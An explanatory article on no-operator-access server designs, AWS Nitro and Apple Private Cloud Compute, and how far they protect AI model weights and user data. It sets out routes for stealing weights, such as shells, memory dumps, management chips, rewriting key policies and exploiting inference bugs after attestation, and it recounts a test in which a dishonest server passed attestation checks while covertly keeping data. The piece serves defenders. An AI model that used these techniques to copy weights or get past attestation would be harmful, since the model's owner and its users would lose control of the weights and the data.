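# Servers that operators cannot log in to, and whether they can protect AI model weights

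## What an operator can normally do on a running server

A no-operator-access server is a production server built with no way to open a live command session or read the memory of the protected programs it runs. Amazon Web Services (AWS) introduced its version, the Nitro System, in 2017. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, the servers behind its larger AI features, in 2024. In December 2025, AWS extended the approach to the engine of Amazon Bedrock, its service for running AI models. Both companies present these servers as a way to keep customers' data away from their own staff. Companies that serve advanced AI models also have to protect the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model.

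Weights are ordinary data. The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI* quotes OpenAI's description of them as "sequences of numbers stored in a file or series of files". RAND (2024), a US research organization, cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) with a trained model. A thief with the weights would avoid the cost of training, as well as the maker's restrictions and monitoring. The thief would still need computers and the model's architecture, which RAND thinks an attacker might infer from the weights.

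### Hosts, guests and the staff on call

Operators are usually best placed to copy such a file. An operator is a person, or a tool acting for one, that runs and repairs production servers for the company that owns or rents them. An operator's access depends on the layer they work at.

The host is the physical server and the software that controls it. Cloud providers divide a host into guests, or virtual machines, each with its own operating system, memory and storage. The hypervisor is the software that creates the guests and divides the hardware among them. Someone with administrator rights (the "root" account on Linux) can read any file, stop any program and inspect the memory of any process on that operating system. A guest's administrator has this access only within that guest, but an administrator of an ordinary host can reach every guest on the machine, because the hypervisor manages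 the memory they all use.

Companies give operators these rights because services can fail at any hour and in ways that no script handles. AWS lists the usual tasks as killing runaway processes, reading server logs, adjusting configurations and installing temporary patches. Google (2024), describing how it protects its production services, gives three reasons why shell access persisted there even after most staff had stopped needing it: engineers sometimes had to debug a machine directly, they learned how the layers of the system fit together by using the shell, and the higher-level tools might also be down in a disaster.

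Automated tools should be treated with as much suspicion as people. In *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter on Google's engineering practice, Barrett, Joyner and colleagues point out that when a script logs in to web servers to update their settings, anyone who steals the script's credentials in effect controls all of those servers.

### The usual ways in

Interactive access means a live session in which an operator can type arbitrary commands on a running server. The most common form is a remote shell, a text session over the network, usually through a program called SSH. According to Google, a shell on a production service lets an operator change how a running task behaves, steal credentials, and use them to keep long-term access. On a server that runs a model, an operator with an administrator's shell can also read prompts or copy weights out of memory.

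Cloud session tools change how an operator connects to a server, but not what the operator can do once connected. Cornick, Bastikoppa and Ron explain in *Connect to an Amazon EC2 instance by using Session Manager* that AWS's Session Manager lets an operator run shell commands through a web browser, with no open inbound port on the server. The company can set policies on who connects and can log the session. But if the operator tunnels an SSH connection through Session Manager, AWS cannot record what happens inside that connection, because SSH encrypts it.

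An operator can use a serial console to reach a server that has dropped off the network. According to AWS's *EC2 Serial Console for instances*, the console works as if a keyboard and monitor were attached directly to the server, and the session survives a reboot. AWS disables it by default. An open connection typically lasts an hour and continues even after the user's credentials expire, according to AWS's *Connect to the EC2 Serial Console*.

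Debuggers and memory dumps expose the most data in the fewest steps. A debugger attaches to a running program, pauses it at chosen points and displays or alters its variables. A memory dump writes the program's working memory to a file for study elsewhere. Engineers routinely use both for repairs, and both reveal whatever the program had decrypted. On AI servers, the same risk also applies to the accelerators (GPUs and similar chips), which do most of the calculation and are physically separate from the main processor. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, warns that memory dumps and performance counters on the accelerator could bypass the accelerator's own protections.

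Many server boards also carry a baseboard management controller, a separate chip that is unaffected by deleting the shell from the operating system. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2023), says the chip permits remote management and control even when the system is shut down. The NSA, which issued guidance on these chips jointly with CISA, calls their firmware highly privileged and says an attacker can use it to control a server while bypassing traditional security tools. Such an attacker could switch off the checks on what software starts, or tamper with data on attached disks, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs*.

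The last route requires no login. If a server installs any software it receives, an operator can push an unsigned update that contains either a shell or code to send the weights to an outside address. Google considers the software supply chain and administrative access the two primary ways into its production services. For most workloads, it runs only programs built from code that a second engineer has reviewed.

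### Why the weights sit there in the clear

The usual forms of encryption do not fully protect a model while it is running. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) distinguishes data at rest (on a disk), in transit (on a network) and in use (in the middle of a calculation). It was published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body of chip makers, cloud providers and software developers. Companies routinely encrypt data at rest and in transit. Data in use is harder to encrypt, and a model is data in use whenever it answers requests.

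To produce an answer, a process called inference, the hardware repeatedly multiplies numbers derived from the user's prompt by the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that these operations need the actual values of the inputs and the weights. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on encrypted numbers, but they judge that it is not yet usable at the scale and speed of AI inference, where the largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. So the weights must be held decrypted in processor or accelerator memory. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* gives the same reason why Apple could not keep users' requests encrypted end to end.

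Weights are in one respect more exposed than prompts. A prompt is on a few machines for seconds or minutes, but the weights stay loaded for as long as the model is in service. Every server assigned to the model holds a full copy, or part of one if the model is too large for a single machine. A thief needs only one complete copy, which can be taken without access to the whole inference fleet, meaning all the servers on which a company runs its models.

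Encrypting stored weights protects them only if an attacker cannot gain use of the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who has taken over the model company's administrator account at AWS. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in cloud storage, identifies the key that encrypted them, adds themselves to the key's access policy, and decrypts the weights. The attacker never accesses an inference server, so removing the shell from those servers would not prevent this attack.

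### Restricting access and removing it

Most companies respond by restricting who can use these means of access. They follow the principle of least privilege, which gives each person or program only the permissions its task requires. Google applies this principle extensively. Under what it calls access on demand, engineers are not permanent members of sensitive roles but request membership when they need it, typically for less than a day. A second authorized person must approve the request, and Google logs what the engineer then does. Most Google staff have no shell on production machines. They send commands through a proxy that checks each one against rules and passes risky ones to a colleague for approval.

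Each of these controls has a known weakness, and Google's engineers have described several. Barrett and colleagues write that a knowledgeable insider can trivially defeat many tools that record shell sessions, and that even a full transcript may be hard to audit. An engineer may not feel able to turn down a request from a manager, or from someone standing at their desk. Break-glass access is an emergency route around the normal restrictions. It is meant to be rare, logged and reviewed, but they write that it bypasses the authorization system completely. Google lets a single person open a shell without approval in one case, when the company has locked itself out of its own systems. It stores the keys for this offline on tamper-resistant hardware.

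Apple objects that it is exceptionally difficult to set enforceable limits on such access while someone is using it. For example, an administrator who backs up a failing server in good faith may also copy users' private data.

The other approach is to leave out the login mechanism. Operators then use an administrative API, a fixed list of remote requests such as "restart" or "update". Barrett and colleagues describe a script that delivers a new settings file to a web server. If the script logs in by SSH, it can also stop the server for good, start a different program in its place, or read any data within its reach. If the server offers only one operation, "accept this settings file, check it and restart", a stolen credential lets a thief only submit a bad settings file. AWS and Apple both build on this principle. AWS says that even its most privileged operators have no way to log in to a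 Nitro host.

If a server has a shell but a policy forbids using it, somebody has the authority to waive the policy, and during an outage there will be a good argument for doing so. An attacker can exploit the same authority by impersonating the person who holds it. On a server without a shell, even an order from the chief executive cannot open a session, because the server has no program that could do it. The company can still write a new version of the software that includes a shell, but building, approving and installing it takes longer, involves more people and leaves more traces than an emergency login.

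Even after designers remove these abilities, a badly chosen administrative request can restore one of them. For example, a "send diagnostics" command that returns the contents of memory lets an operator dump memory. An attacker who finds a flaw in the remaining software may also be able to run code on the server. The design removes access on demand and shifts much of the responsibility for security to whoever decides what software the server runs.

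### How a server's software is checked

A signed image is a server's complete software with a cryptographic signature attached. The machine checks the signature before running any of the software. If someone adds a remote shell to a copy of the image, the contents no longer match the signature and the machine rejects the copy.

Secure boot applies that check from power-on, with each stage of startup verifying the next before handing over to it. If a technician swaps in a disk with an altered operating system, startup halts when a stage finds no valid signature on the next one.

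Nothing earlier can verify the first check, so it relies on a root of trust, a chip or key that every later check assumes is trustworthy. A typical example is a key that the manufacturer fixes permanently in the processor, which uses it to check the first piece of startup code. If the matching secret key leaks, an attacker can sign software that the processor will accept as genuine.

Secure boot protects a machine from bad software but gives other parties no proof of what the machine has started. Attestation provides that proof in a statement signed by hardware. In the sequence that the Confidential Computing Consortium sets out, the checking party sends a fresh challenge, and the trusted hardware gathers evidence of the machine's software and signs it together with the challenge. The checking party then verifies the signature, compares the evidence with approved values, and confirms that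 its own challenge is included, which rules out a replay of an old report. In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, a key service releases the key to the weights only after it has verified a server's attestation, and it encrypts that key so that only the attested program can decrypt it. Attestation identifies software but doesn't show whether it is safe, so an image that contains a shell will pass if someone has put it on the approved list.

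Confidential computing refers to processor features that isolate a workload's memory from the rest of the machine, including its administrator, and usually encrypt it. A cloud administrator who dumps the memory of a protected virtual machine from the host gets unreadable data. The Confidential Computing Consortium aims only to make such access not "economically or logically viable". Its threat model covers attacks such as plugging a device into a port, but generally excludes invasive work on the chip itself and tampering during its manufacture.

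Confidential computing protects a guest virtual machine from the host it runs on. Removing operator access is a separate measure, because if the guest contains a shell, the company that rents it can still log in and read everything in it.

### Four groups a design might exclude

RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts to list 38 ways of stealing model weights, in nine categories that range from software flaws and stolen credentials to bribery and armed break-in. The experts disagreed on many points but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. For a server that runs someone else's model, the insiders include at least three groups of people, and anyone using a stolen account belongs to a fourth.

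The model company's own staff have the most direct access. They hold administrator rights inside the guests, write the software that handles the weights, and often control the keys. To exclude them, the company must remove interactive access to the guest and limit what any one of them can do to the software and the key policy. For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the company may want to prevent even itself from directly accessing the weights, from the start of training.

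The cloud provider's staff can reach a customer's machine through the host, the hypervisor and the control plane (the interfaces for stopping, copying or reconfiguring customers' machines). Google limits its cloud staff's access by role and requires approval from several parties. To guard against these staff, a model company can ask for confidential computing, a host without operator access, or both, but it has to rely on the provider or an outside reviewer for evidence that operators really have no access to the host.

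Data-center technicians can touch the hardware even if they have no account on any server. According to Google (2024), anyone on the floor of a conventional data center could plug a USB stick carrying malware into an exposed front port. Google removes or disables such ports, locks down the management controllers, and encloses some racks in cabinets with alarms. When signals such as a rack-door alarm and an opened chassis coincide, its systems can shut down sensitive services and wipe their data.

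An outsider who steals a staff account can do whatever its owner could. Apple notes that ransomware gangs routinely go after administrators' credentials for this reason, and RAND observes that measures against insiders also work against people impersonating them. Two-person approval helps less here than it appears to. Barrett and colleagues point out that everyone who approves requests in a large organization tends to use the same kind of centrally managed workstation, so an attacker who can compromise one may be able to compromise several and supply both the request and the approval. If the server has no shell, the attacker gets the administrative API and whatever control the stolen accounts have over software and keys.

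## The published design of the AWS Nitro System

AWS opened EC2, its service for renting virtual machines, in 2006, and operators could log in to its early servers. These ran Xen, an open-source hypervisor. According to AWS's *Traditional virtualization primer*, a hypervisor itself does fairly little. A guest virtual machine runs most of its instructions directly on the processor, and the hypervisor steps in only for sensitive ones, such as a write to the processor's control registers. But guests also need disks and network connections, which the host has to imitate in software, and the host needs programs to start, stop and monitor guests. Xen puts this software in a privileged virtual machine called dom0, which runs a general-purpose operating system. On early EC2 servers, this was Amazon Linux. An operator with root in dom0 has the full access of a host administrator, because the guests'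 disk and network traffic passes through dom0 and Xen lets it read their memory.

AWS dismantled dom0 in stages. Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, gives a machine transcript of a talk in which AWS staff recall moving networking first, then storage, then management, monitoring and security, each onto a circuit board with its own processor. The original aim was efficiency, since every function that left the main processor freed capacity for more paying guests. The separation between AWS's staff and those guests came along with it. By the launch of the C5 server type in 2017, dom0 had nothing left to do and AWS eliminated it, according to AWS's *The Nitro System journey*. A much smaller hypervisor based on KVM, the virtualization software in Linux, took over from Xen. AWS (2024) states that Nitro underlies every EC2 instance type launched since the start of 2018. (An instance is AWS's word for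 a rented machine, usually a guest.)

### Cards, chip and hypervisor

AWS calls the new boards Nitro Cards. Each is a small computer with its own firmware. It shares an enclosure and a power supply with the main board but is physically separate from the processors that run customers' programs. Different cards handle networking, local disks, and remote disk volumes, which AWS sells as Elastic Block Store (EBS). The cards also encrypt the data that passes through them. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, the plaintext keys exist only in the cards' working memory, where neither AWS operators nor customers' code can reach them. The most important card, the Nitro Controller, manages the other parts of the server and is the only gateway between the server and AWS's management network.

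The Nitro Security Chip sits on the main board and intercepts every attempt to write to the board's firmware storage. It is also between the main processor and the baseboard management controller, the always-on chip that CISA and the NSA warned about, so AWS can firewall that connection. These protections matter most on bare-metal servers, which customers rent whole, without a hypervisor. Without the chip, a tenant with full control of the processor might alter the firmware and leave the change for the next tenant.

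The Nitro Hypervisor divides processors and memory among the guests and assigns each guest its share of the cards. It has no networking software, general-purpose file system, peripheral drivers, shell or other interactive mode. AWS argues that an attacker who exploited a bug to run code inside it would have few tools and no route to the network. Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, reports formal proofs about the component that keeps guests apart on servers with AWS's Graviton5 processor. The public description of the cards is less detailed about remote login. *Security benefits of the Nitro architecture*, a summary by the consultancy Xebia, says remote login is "disabled" on the Nitro components that run an operating system, which does not establish that the login software is absent.

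### From power-on to the first guest

The Controller is the server's root of trust, and it starts before the main processors do. It first runs code that the manufacturer fixed in the chip's read-only memory. That code measures and verifies the next stage of firmware. Measuring software means computing its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the software changes. Later in startup, a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which records measurements and protects keys, takes part in the check. If nothing has changed, keys locked in the TPM make it possible to decrypt the rest of the server's software. Otherwise, that software stays encrypted and the server goes out of service without hosting any customer.

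Meanwhile, the Security Chip holds the main processors and the baseboard management controller in reset, so neither can run code. The Nitro Controller checks their firmware, then signals the chip to release them. The processors start from a read-only disk, presented by the Nitro Controller, that contains a signed copy of the hypervisor. A technician who tampered with the management controller's firmware would therefore have to get the altered version past the Nitro Controller's check at the next restart.

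AWS can also replace the whole hypervisor while guests keep running, with an almost imperceptible effect on them. This lets AWS fix security flaws quickly, but it also means that a guest's protection depends on every hypervisor version it runs on, including those AWS installs after it starts.

### One maintenance request

AWS calls its set of administrative APIs limited but does not list them in its whitepaper on Nitro's security. Stopping a virtual machine is a fair example, since the hypervisor accepts start and stop commands, among others. An AWS operator might have to do this when a customer's virtual machine hangs.

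The operator signs in from a managed workstation with a hardware security token and receives short-lived credentials. AWS traces each action to a named person, allows no shared team accounts, and requires several people to approve sensitive operations. The operator's request then goes to the EC2 control plane. Each service there may call only the operations its job needs, so a service that attaches disks does not have general control over the server.

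To stop a guest, the control plane calls the Nitro Controller over an encrypted network that carries only management traffic. The Controller authenticates the caller, checks that the caller is allowed to use the operation, and logs the call. AWS says it has proved that the code parsing these messages has no memory-safety errors on any input. The Controller passes the command to the hypervisor over a private channel inside the server, and the hypervisor stops the guest and returns a result. On a bare-metal server, the Controller instead uses the Security Chip and its own connection to the management controller.

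According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, neither the hypervisor nor the Controller ever opens an outbound connection, and they send logs and performance figures only when the control plane requests them. An attempt to open one therefore indicates a bug or a break-in, and AWS has set its systems to raise an alarm if this happens. The rule applies only to Nitro's own components. A guest can still send traffic to the internet, so the alarm would not catch a compromised inference program that was sending weights out over its ordinary network connection.

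According to AWS, none of the administrative APIs gives operators access to customer data, so they can't request a shell, a memory dump or the contents of a disk. Some features have to handle a guest's memory. Hibernation, for example, saves it so that the machine can resume later. AWS's *Confidential computing* describes dedicated agents that encrypt the memory end to end for these features, so operators cannot read the copy. AWS has not published a list of the requests operators can make, so outsiders have to trust its account or rely on a reviewer with inside access, as the security company NCC Group had in 2023. When operators can't diagnose a fault through remote requests, AWS tries to reproduce it on separate debugging hardware.

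The way a server obtains a disk key shows how AWS keeps operators out of this path too. AWS's *Putting the pieces together* traces what happens when a customer attaches an encrypted volume:

1. The control plane sends the volume's encrypted key to AWS's Key Management Service (KMS), along with a public key that belongs to the particular host.
2. KMS checks that the customer has recently authorized the use of the key, and decrypts it.
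3. KMS encrypts the result again with the host's public key and sends it to the host.
4. The Nitro Card on that host, which alone has the matching private key, recovers the disk key and keeps it in working memory while the volume is attached.

An operator who copied the traffic at any point would get only ciphertext.

### Whom the claim covers

AWS claims that no person or system has any mechanism to log in to a Nitro host, read an instance's memory, or read customer data on encrypted local disks or encrypted EBS volumes. It says these restrictions are technical and that no operator can bypass them, whatever their privileges. AWS later added the commitment to its Service Terms. Global Security Mag's *Delivering on the AWS Digital Sovereignty Pledge* reproduces the new wording, which says AWS personnel have "no technical means or APIs" for reaching customers' content. The contract gives customers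 legal standing if the statement proves false, but it doesn't give them a way to check it.

AWS makes the claim for the servers that run EC2 and for some other services, including KMS, but not for everything it sells. For its other services, AWS describes extra controls that apply when staff need to reach internal resources that may hold customer data, which implies that staff can sometimes reach them. AWS had to do separate work to exclude its own staff from the engine that runs models for Bedrock.

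AWS also encrypts the memory of instances that use its Graviton2 processors, Intel's Ice Lake, AMD's Milan, or later generations of each, to protect against someone with physical access attaching equipment to the memory. AWS says its claim about operators also covers data that customers send to GPUs and other accelerators. But its list of encrypted memory includes only that of main processors, and during inference most of the weights are in the accelerators' memory.

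Nitro also differs from what chip makers usually call confidential computing, in which the processor shields a guest from the hypervisor. On an ordinary Nitro server, the hypervisor enforces the isolation, so customers have to trust AWS's software. AWS uses "confidential computing" for both arrangements.

The claim also does not cover customers' access to their own instances. Nitro provides a serial console for that access, and a company that rents a Nitro server to run an AI model must block its own engineers' access itself.

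### Locking out the customer's own staff

AWS first offered a partial remedy, Nitro Enclaves, in October 2020 (AWS, 2020). An enclave is a small virtual machine that takes some of the processor cores and memory of an existing instance, called the parent. According to AWS's *Nitro Enclaves concepts*, an enclave has its own operating system kernel, no network connection and no permanent storage. It communicates only through a local channel to the parent, and even the parent's root user cannot read its memory. A company can put its most sensitive code in the enclave and leave the rest of the application outside.

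The isolation still depends on what the customer puts in the image. In another of the talks that Kazuya transcribed, Alex Graf, an AWS engineer, says that an enclave allows no interactive access unless the customer puts an SSH server behind the local channel. According to the same talk, an enclave also cannot use a GPU, which is a more serious limit for AI companies. AWS has published a worked example of a language model running inside an enclave, but on an instance with only CPUs.

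Customers also asked for networking and storage, and AWS's product staff concluded that an enclave with all of these would amount to an ordinary instance. They instead brought the enclave's main advantage, attestation, to ordinary instances. They built this on NitroTPM, a virtual TPM attached to an instance, which dates to 2022 (Wilson, 2026, *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*). In September 2025, AWS (2025) announced EC2 instance attestation, which also covers instances with GPUs and AI chips. Before then, customers could build an instance without a login but could not verify that a given machine was configured that way.

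The customer still has to prevent its own operators from logging in to the instance. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* recommends removing all interactive access, including only trusted software, configuring a firewall inside the instance, making all storage read-only, and allowing access only through authenticated and logged API calls. AWS staff say in talks that disabling a user's SSH rights is not enough, and that the image should not contain an SSH server at all. Their sample image also leaves out the agent for Session Manager, the browser-based shell described earlier. Read-only storage matters for weights in particular because, if the program wrote decrypted weights to an attached volume, staff with rights over the customer's AWS account might be able to copy the volume and read it on another machine.

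### How a machine proves what it started

AWS distributes a server's software as a machine image (AMI). For attestation, the customer builds an "attestable" image, and the build tool computes the measurements that a machine running it should produce. When the machine starts, NitroTPM computes them afresh and stores them in numbered platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software cannot simply write a value into a PCR. It can only extend it, which replaces the old value with a hash of the old value and the new measurement together:

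new PCR = hash(old PCR, measurement)

An intruder who gains control later cannot set a register back to the value of a clean start.

PCR4 records the program that boots the system. In an attestable image, this is a single file containing the Linux kernel, the startup files and the kernel's command line, which includes a hash of the entire root file system. PCR4 therefore covers all the software in the image. If an engineer adds an SSH server, the file system's hash changes, which changes the command line, the boot file and PCR4. PCR12 covers the command line passed to the boot file, so an engineer can't get around the check by supplying different startup options.

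Other parties receive these measurements in an attestation document signed by the Nitro Hypervisor. The signature shows that the machine runs on Nitro, and the measurements show which image it started.

### A worked key release

An AI company can use this document to decide which machines may decrypt its weights. The example below combines a key policy from AWS's documentation with a demonstration from the talk by Graf and a colleague. In the demonstration, they protected a 4-gigabyte copy of the open Mistral 7B model and ran it on an instance with an Nvidia GPU.

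1. The company builds its image without any login and notes the expected value of PCR4.
2. It asks KMS for a data key, encrypts the weights with it, and stores the encrypted weights next to an encrypted copy of the data key. KMS keeps the master key that can decrypt that copy.
3. It attaches a policy to the master key. KMS may decrypt only for a machine with a certain role (an identity that AWS assigns to machines), and only if the request carries an attestation document with the expected PCR4 and a PCR12 of all zeros, meaning that nobody passed extra startup options.
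4. An inference server starts from the image. Its program creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one in memory, and obtains an attestation document that includes the public one.
5. The server sends KMS the encrypted data key and the document.
6. KMS verifies that the document is genuine and compares the role and the measurements with the policy. If they match, it decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the server's public key, and returns the result.
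7. The server recovers the data key with its private key, decrypts the weights and loads them.

If an engineer steals the role's credentials and sends the same request from a laptop, KMS refuses it because the request has no attestation document. If the engineer submits a document copied from a running server, KMS responds, but only that server's private key can decrypt the response. KMS also refuses requests from a server that started from an image with a hidden shell, because that image produces a different PCR4.

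The policy does not protect the weights from anyone who can change it. An administrator of the master key can add a statement that allows decryption without attestation, which is essentially the attack on key permissions that Pattern Labs and Anthropic described. Whoever ran step 2 could also be left with a usable copy of the data key because, according to AWS, KMS normally returns a new data key in plaintext. If the request carries an attestation document, KMS instead encrypts the new key to the requesting machine, so the company can encrypt the weights inside a closed server too.

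A policy tied to PCR4 accepts only one exact build, so the company has to change the policy with every release. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* gives PCR7 as an alternative. PCR7 records which signing certificate the machine accepts at startup, so one policy can cover every image signed with that certificate. But old images, including any with known flaws, continue to pass until the company issues a new certificate and updates the policy. Anyone who can sign an image with the certificate can also get the weights released to that image.

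Attestation also covers only how a machine started. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* bases the measurements on the initial boot state. If an attacker uses a malformed request to exploit a bug in the inference program an hour after the machine starts, the registers that the policy checks stay the same and KMS continues to release keys to the machine. The root file system is read-only, so any changes the attacker makes to it disappear at the next restart, but the attacker may have copied the weights by then.

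Customers must still trust AWS, because its hypervisor signs the attestation document and its key service, KMS, checks it. AWS also controls the earliest startup code in each instance. PCR0 and PCR1 would normally measure that code, but AWS keeps their values constant so that it can update the code safely. A customer therefore cannot tell from the document which version a machine ran. A company can build its own service to validate the documents instead of using KMS, but it will still be checking AWS's signature.

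## The published design of Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute (PCC) answers Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for the model on a user's iPhone, iPad or Mac. Apple designed the chips, ran the servers, wrote the software and trained the model, so it had to lock its own staff out of everything, whereas AWS leaves customers to lock out their own engineers. Apple outlined the design in June 2024. That October, it added a Security Guide and the source code of some security components, as it announced in *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*.

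The servers, which Apple calls nodes, use the same family of chips as its phones and computers. Their operating system is a cut-down version of iOS and macOS. In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centers and to chips from other makers, but according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the original five requirements still apply.

### Five requirements

Apple had particular failures of ordinary cloud services in mind. A provider might promise not to log users' requests and then release a version that logs them by accident, and no outsider could tell. Engineers might record thousands of requests while they troubleshoot a load balancer, a machine that spreads incoming traffic over many servers and often decrypts it on the way. Apple therefore set these requirements for PCC:

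1. Stateless computation on personal data. A node may use a request only to answer it and may keep nothing afterwards, not even for debugging. Nobody but the user may see the data, even while the node is working on it.
2. Enforceable guarantees. Technical means must enforce every promise, and no promise may depend on an outside component such as a load balancer.
3. No privileged runtime access. No interface may let Apple's staff get around the privacy protections, even during an outage, and nobody may widen the staff's access to a running node by loading extra software.
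4. Non-targetability. An attacker who wants one particular user's data must have to attack the system broadly, which makes detection likely.
5. Verifiable transparency. Outside researchers must be able to inspect the software and confirm that production nodes run the same software.

"No privileged runtime access" is Apple's version of a no-operator-access design. Non-targetability covers cases where a capable attacker still gets into some nodes.

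### No privileged runtime access

Apple left remote shells and interactive debugging tools off the nodes. Nobody can turn on Developer Mode, the setting on Apple devices that lets programmers run and debug their own software.

An operator who copied a shell program onto a PCC node could not start it, because the shell is not in the node's trust cache. This is a list of approved programs that Apple has signed for that particular node, and only programs on the list can run. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor inside Apple's chips, loads the list, and nothing can change it while the node is running. The operator might instead try to place the shell's instructions in the memory of a program that is already running. Some software, such as a web browser, generates machine code as it runs and needs memory areas that allow this. Attackers often abuse such areas, and PCC nodes do not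 allow them. To add a shell, Apple would have to sign new software for the node.

Code signing does not stop an attacker from exploiting a bug in an approved program. To make that harder, Apple wrote the software that receives and dispatches requests in Swift, a programming language that prevents most memory errors. The first stage of processing has separate memory, so an attacker who hijacks it with a malformed request does not immediately reach the later stages.

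According to a system description that Apple's management issued in June 2026, a node also enters Restricted Execution Mode before it handles any user data. In this mode, a process can run only if Apple has defined a policy for it. Debugging and administrative commands have no such policy, so they fail from then on.

Operators still need to know whether the nodes are healthy, but PCC has no general-purpose logging. On an ordinary server, an engineer investigating a bug can add code that writes the whole request to a log file. On PCC, only logs and metrics whose structure Apple has fixed and audited in advance can leave a node, and a program called splunkloggingd, whose source code Apple has published, filters the logs on their way out. An operator could learn from a metric that replies have become slow, but could not see one of the slow requests. The logs do carry some information about requests.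 A researcher used a flaw, which MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) lists as fixed, to redirect logs in Apple's test environment and saw details such as token counts, according to Cyber Security News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*.

Apple also keeps some remote control over running nodes. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' online documents, recorded the Security Guide's table of contents in 2026. The guide has a chapter on settings and files that Apple can send to a node to manage its behavior, and another on "privacy-aware" management, observation and debugging. Its appendices cover the configuration parameters and the programs that read settings at run time. AWS has published no comparable list of parameters for Nitro. Outsiders can search Apple's list for a setting that would quietly restore an operator's access, though the list may not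 include every command an operator can send.

### One request, from phone to node

The device's software determines whether a request goes to PCC. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices for *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* and found that a device proofreads text locally but sends it to PCC to be summarized. The device does not show users where a request is processed, and they cannot restrict the device to the local model.

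Apple has to limit PCC to its customers' devices without learning who sends each request. It relies on blind signatures, a method that lets Apple sign a token without seeing it. When the token comes back, Apple can recognize its own signature but cannot tell which device it signed the token for. A device first identifies itself to a separate Apple service and receives a long-lived token in this way. It then exchanges that token for a batch of one-time tokens. From there, a request to summarize an email proceeds as follows:

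1. The phone contacts PCC through a relay that another company operates. The relay sees the phone's network address but cannot read the traffic. Apple's machines can read the routing details, such as which model the phone needs, but do not see the address.
2. Apple's load balancer replies with a small set of nodes that are probably free.
3. The phone checks each node's certificate, which Apple issues only after inspecting the hardware, and its attestation.
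4. It compares the attested measurements with the transparency log, a public record of PCC releases. Apple can add to the log but cannot remove an entry without detection. The phone drops any node whose software is not in the log.
5. It encrypts the email and the model settings, and then encrypts the key to that package separately for each node that passed. It encloses its long-lived token in the package and attaches a one-time token outside.
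6. Apple's gateway checks the one-time token and passes on the package, which it has no key to open.
7. A node recovers the key with the private key in its Secure Enclave, decrypts the email, checks the long-lived token, writes the summary, sends it back and deletes the data.

An attacker who controls the load balancer cannot send a chosen person's requests to a compromised node without also controlling the relay, because the load balancer has no information about whose requests they are. An attacker who controls just one node can decrypt only the small share of requests that phones happen to encrypt for it.

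PCC can also split the work on a request across several nodes. The phone cannot check all of them in advance, so nodes validate one another's attestations on the phone's behalf, according to the Security Guide's contents page.

When Dittmar and colleagues sent altered tokens to the live service, its checks were looser than Apple's documentation describes. It accepted a "one-time" token between two and five times, and it did not verify the signature on the long-lived one. These gaps mostly affect Apple's control over who uses PCC. However, the researchers also found that a value attached to the tokens lets anyone who holds it and both tokens recognize requests from the same device. Apple gives all three only to the node that processes the request.

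### What a node can keep

Apple says the private keys that decrypt requests cannot leave the Secure Enclave, so someone who records encrypted requests on the network and later obtains a node's disk still cannot read the requests.

At every restart, the Secure Enclave creates new random encryption keys for the node's data volume and never saves them, a design Apple calls Ephemeral Data Mode. If a faulty program writes a user's email to the disk, the file becomes unreadable at the next restart because its key no longer exists. Until then, the email's safety depends on the software that can read the disk.

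Deletion from memory also depends on software. Dittmar and colleagues point out that no cryptographic protocol can force a node to forget a request it has decrypted. The inference program deletes each request's data when it finishes, and the node periodically discards and replaces the memory spaces that handled user data, in case a bug left data behind.

How stateless a node can be also depends on what Apple uses it for. The security firm Trail of Bits, in *PCC* (2024), observed that Apple's promise could hold for inference but not for training, because a model that learns from data retains some of it. Apple's post mentioned only inference. ConductAtlas has since recorded a chapter on a newer agent for conversations of several turns. The guide says this agent works with "bounded cross-request state", which means a node has to keep some information between requests.

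### What the phone's check can establish

The phone confirms that a node runs software from the public log but, as with any attestation, not that the software is trustworthy. Apple Reference Image, which Apple introduced in September 2026 to prove that a photograph came from a real camera, prompted Husain and Nguyen (2026) to test the consequences of this limit in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*. The feature sends the raw photograph to PCC, where the software must decrypt it to produce the finished picture.

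Husain and Nguyen did not test PCC itself. They built two small servers and a client that imitated its checks, and entered both servers' software in a test log. The servers processed the same 27 photographs and returned identical files, byte for byte, and the client accepted both. But one server also secretly stored about 48 kilobytes for each photograph. This was part of a gradient, the set of adjustments that a neural network would make to its parameters in order to learn from the picture. In a simple network, the gradient for one neuron's weights is the input multiplied by a single number, the gradient for its bias:

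input = weight gradient ÷ bias gradient

Husain and Nguyen used this to recover almost exactly the reduced 64 × 64 pixel picture that the network had received. When they removed the dishonest server's software from the log, the client rejected the server.

The result follows almost directly from the setup, since the test log had approved the dishonest software. The test server could also write to an ordinary disk, whereas a PCC node loses its disk keys at each restart and sends out only pre-specified logs. A dishonest PCC release would therefore need a hidden way to send the copies out. Researchers could look for one in the binaries, the finished programs that Apple publishes, but Apple may publish them up to 90 days after it adds a release to the log. Until then, phones accept software that no outsider has been able to inspect. Researchers also cannot rebuild the binaries from source code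 to check that they match, so they must study the binaries directly. Husain and Nguyen stress that they have no evidence that Apple trains on these photographs.

### How PCC differs from Nitro

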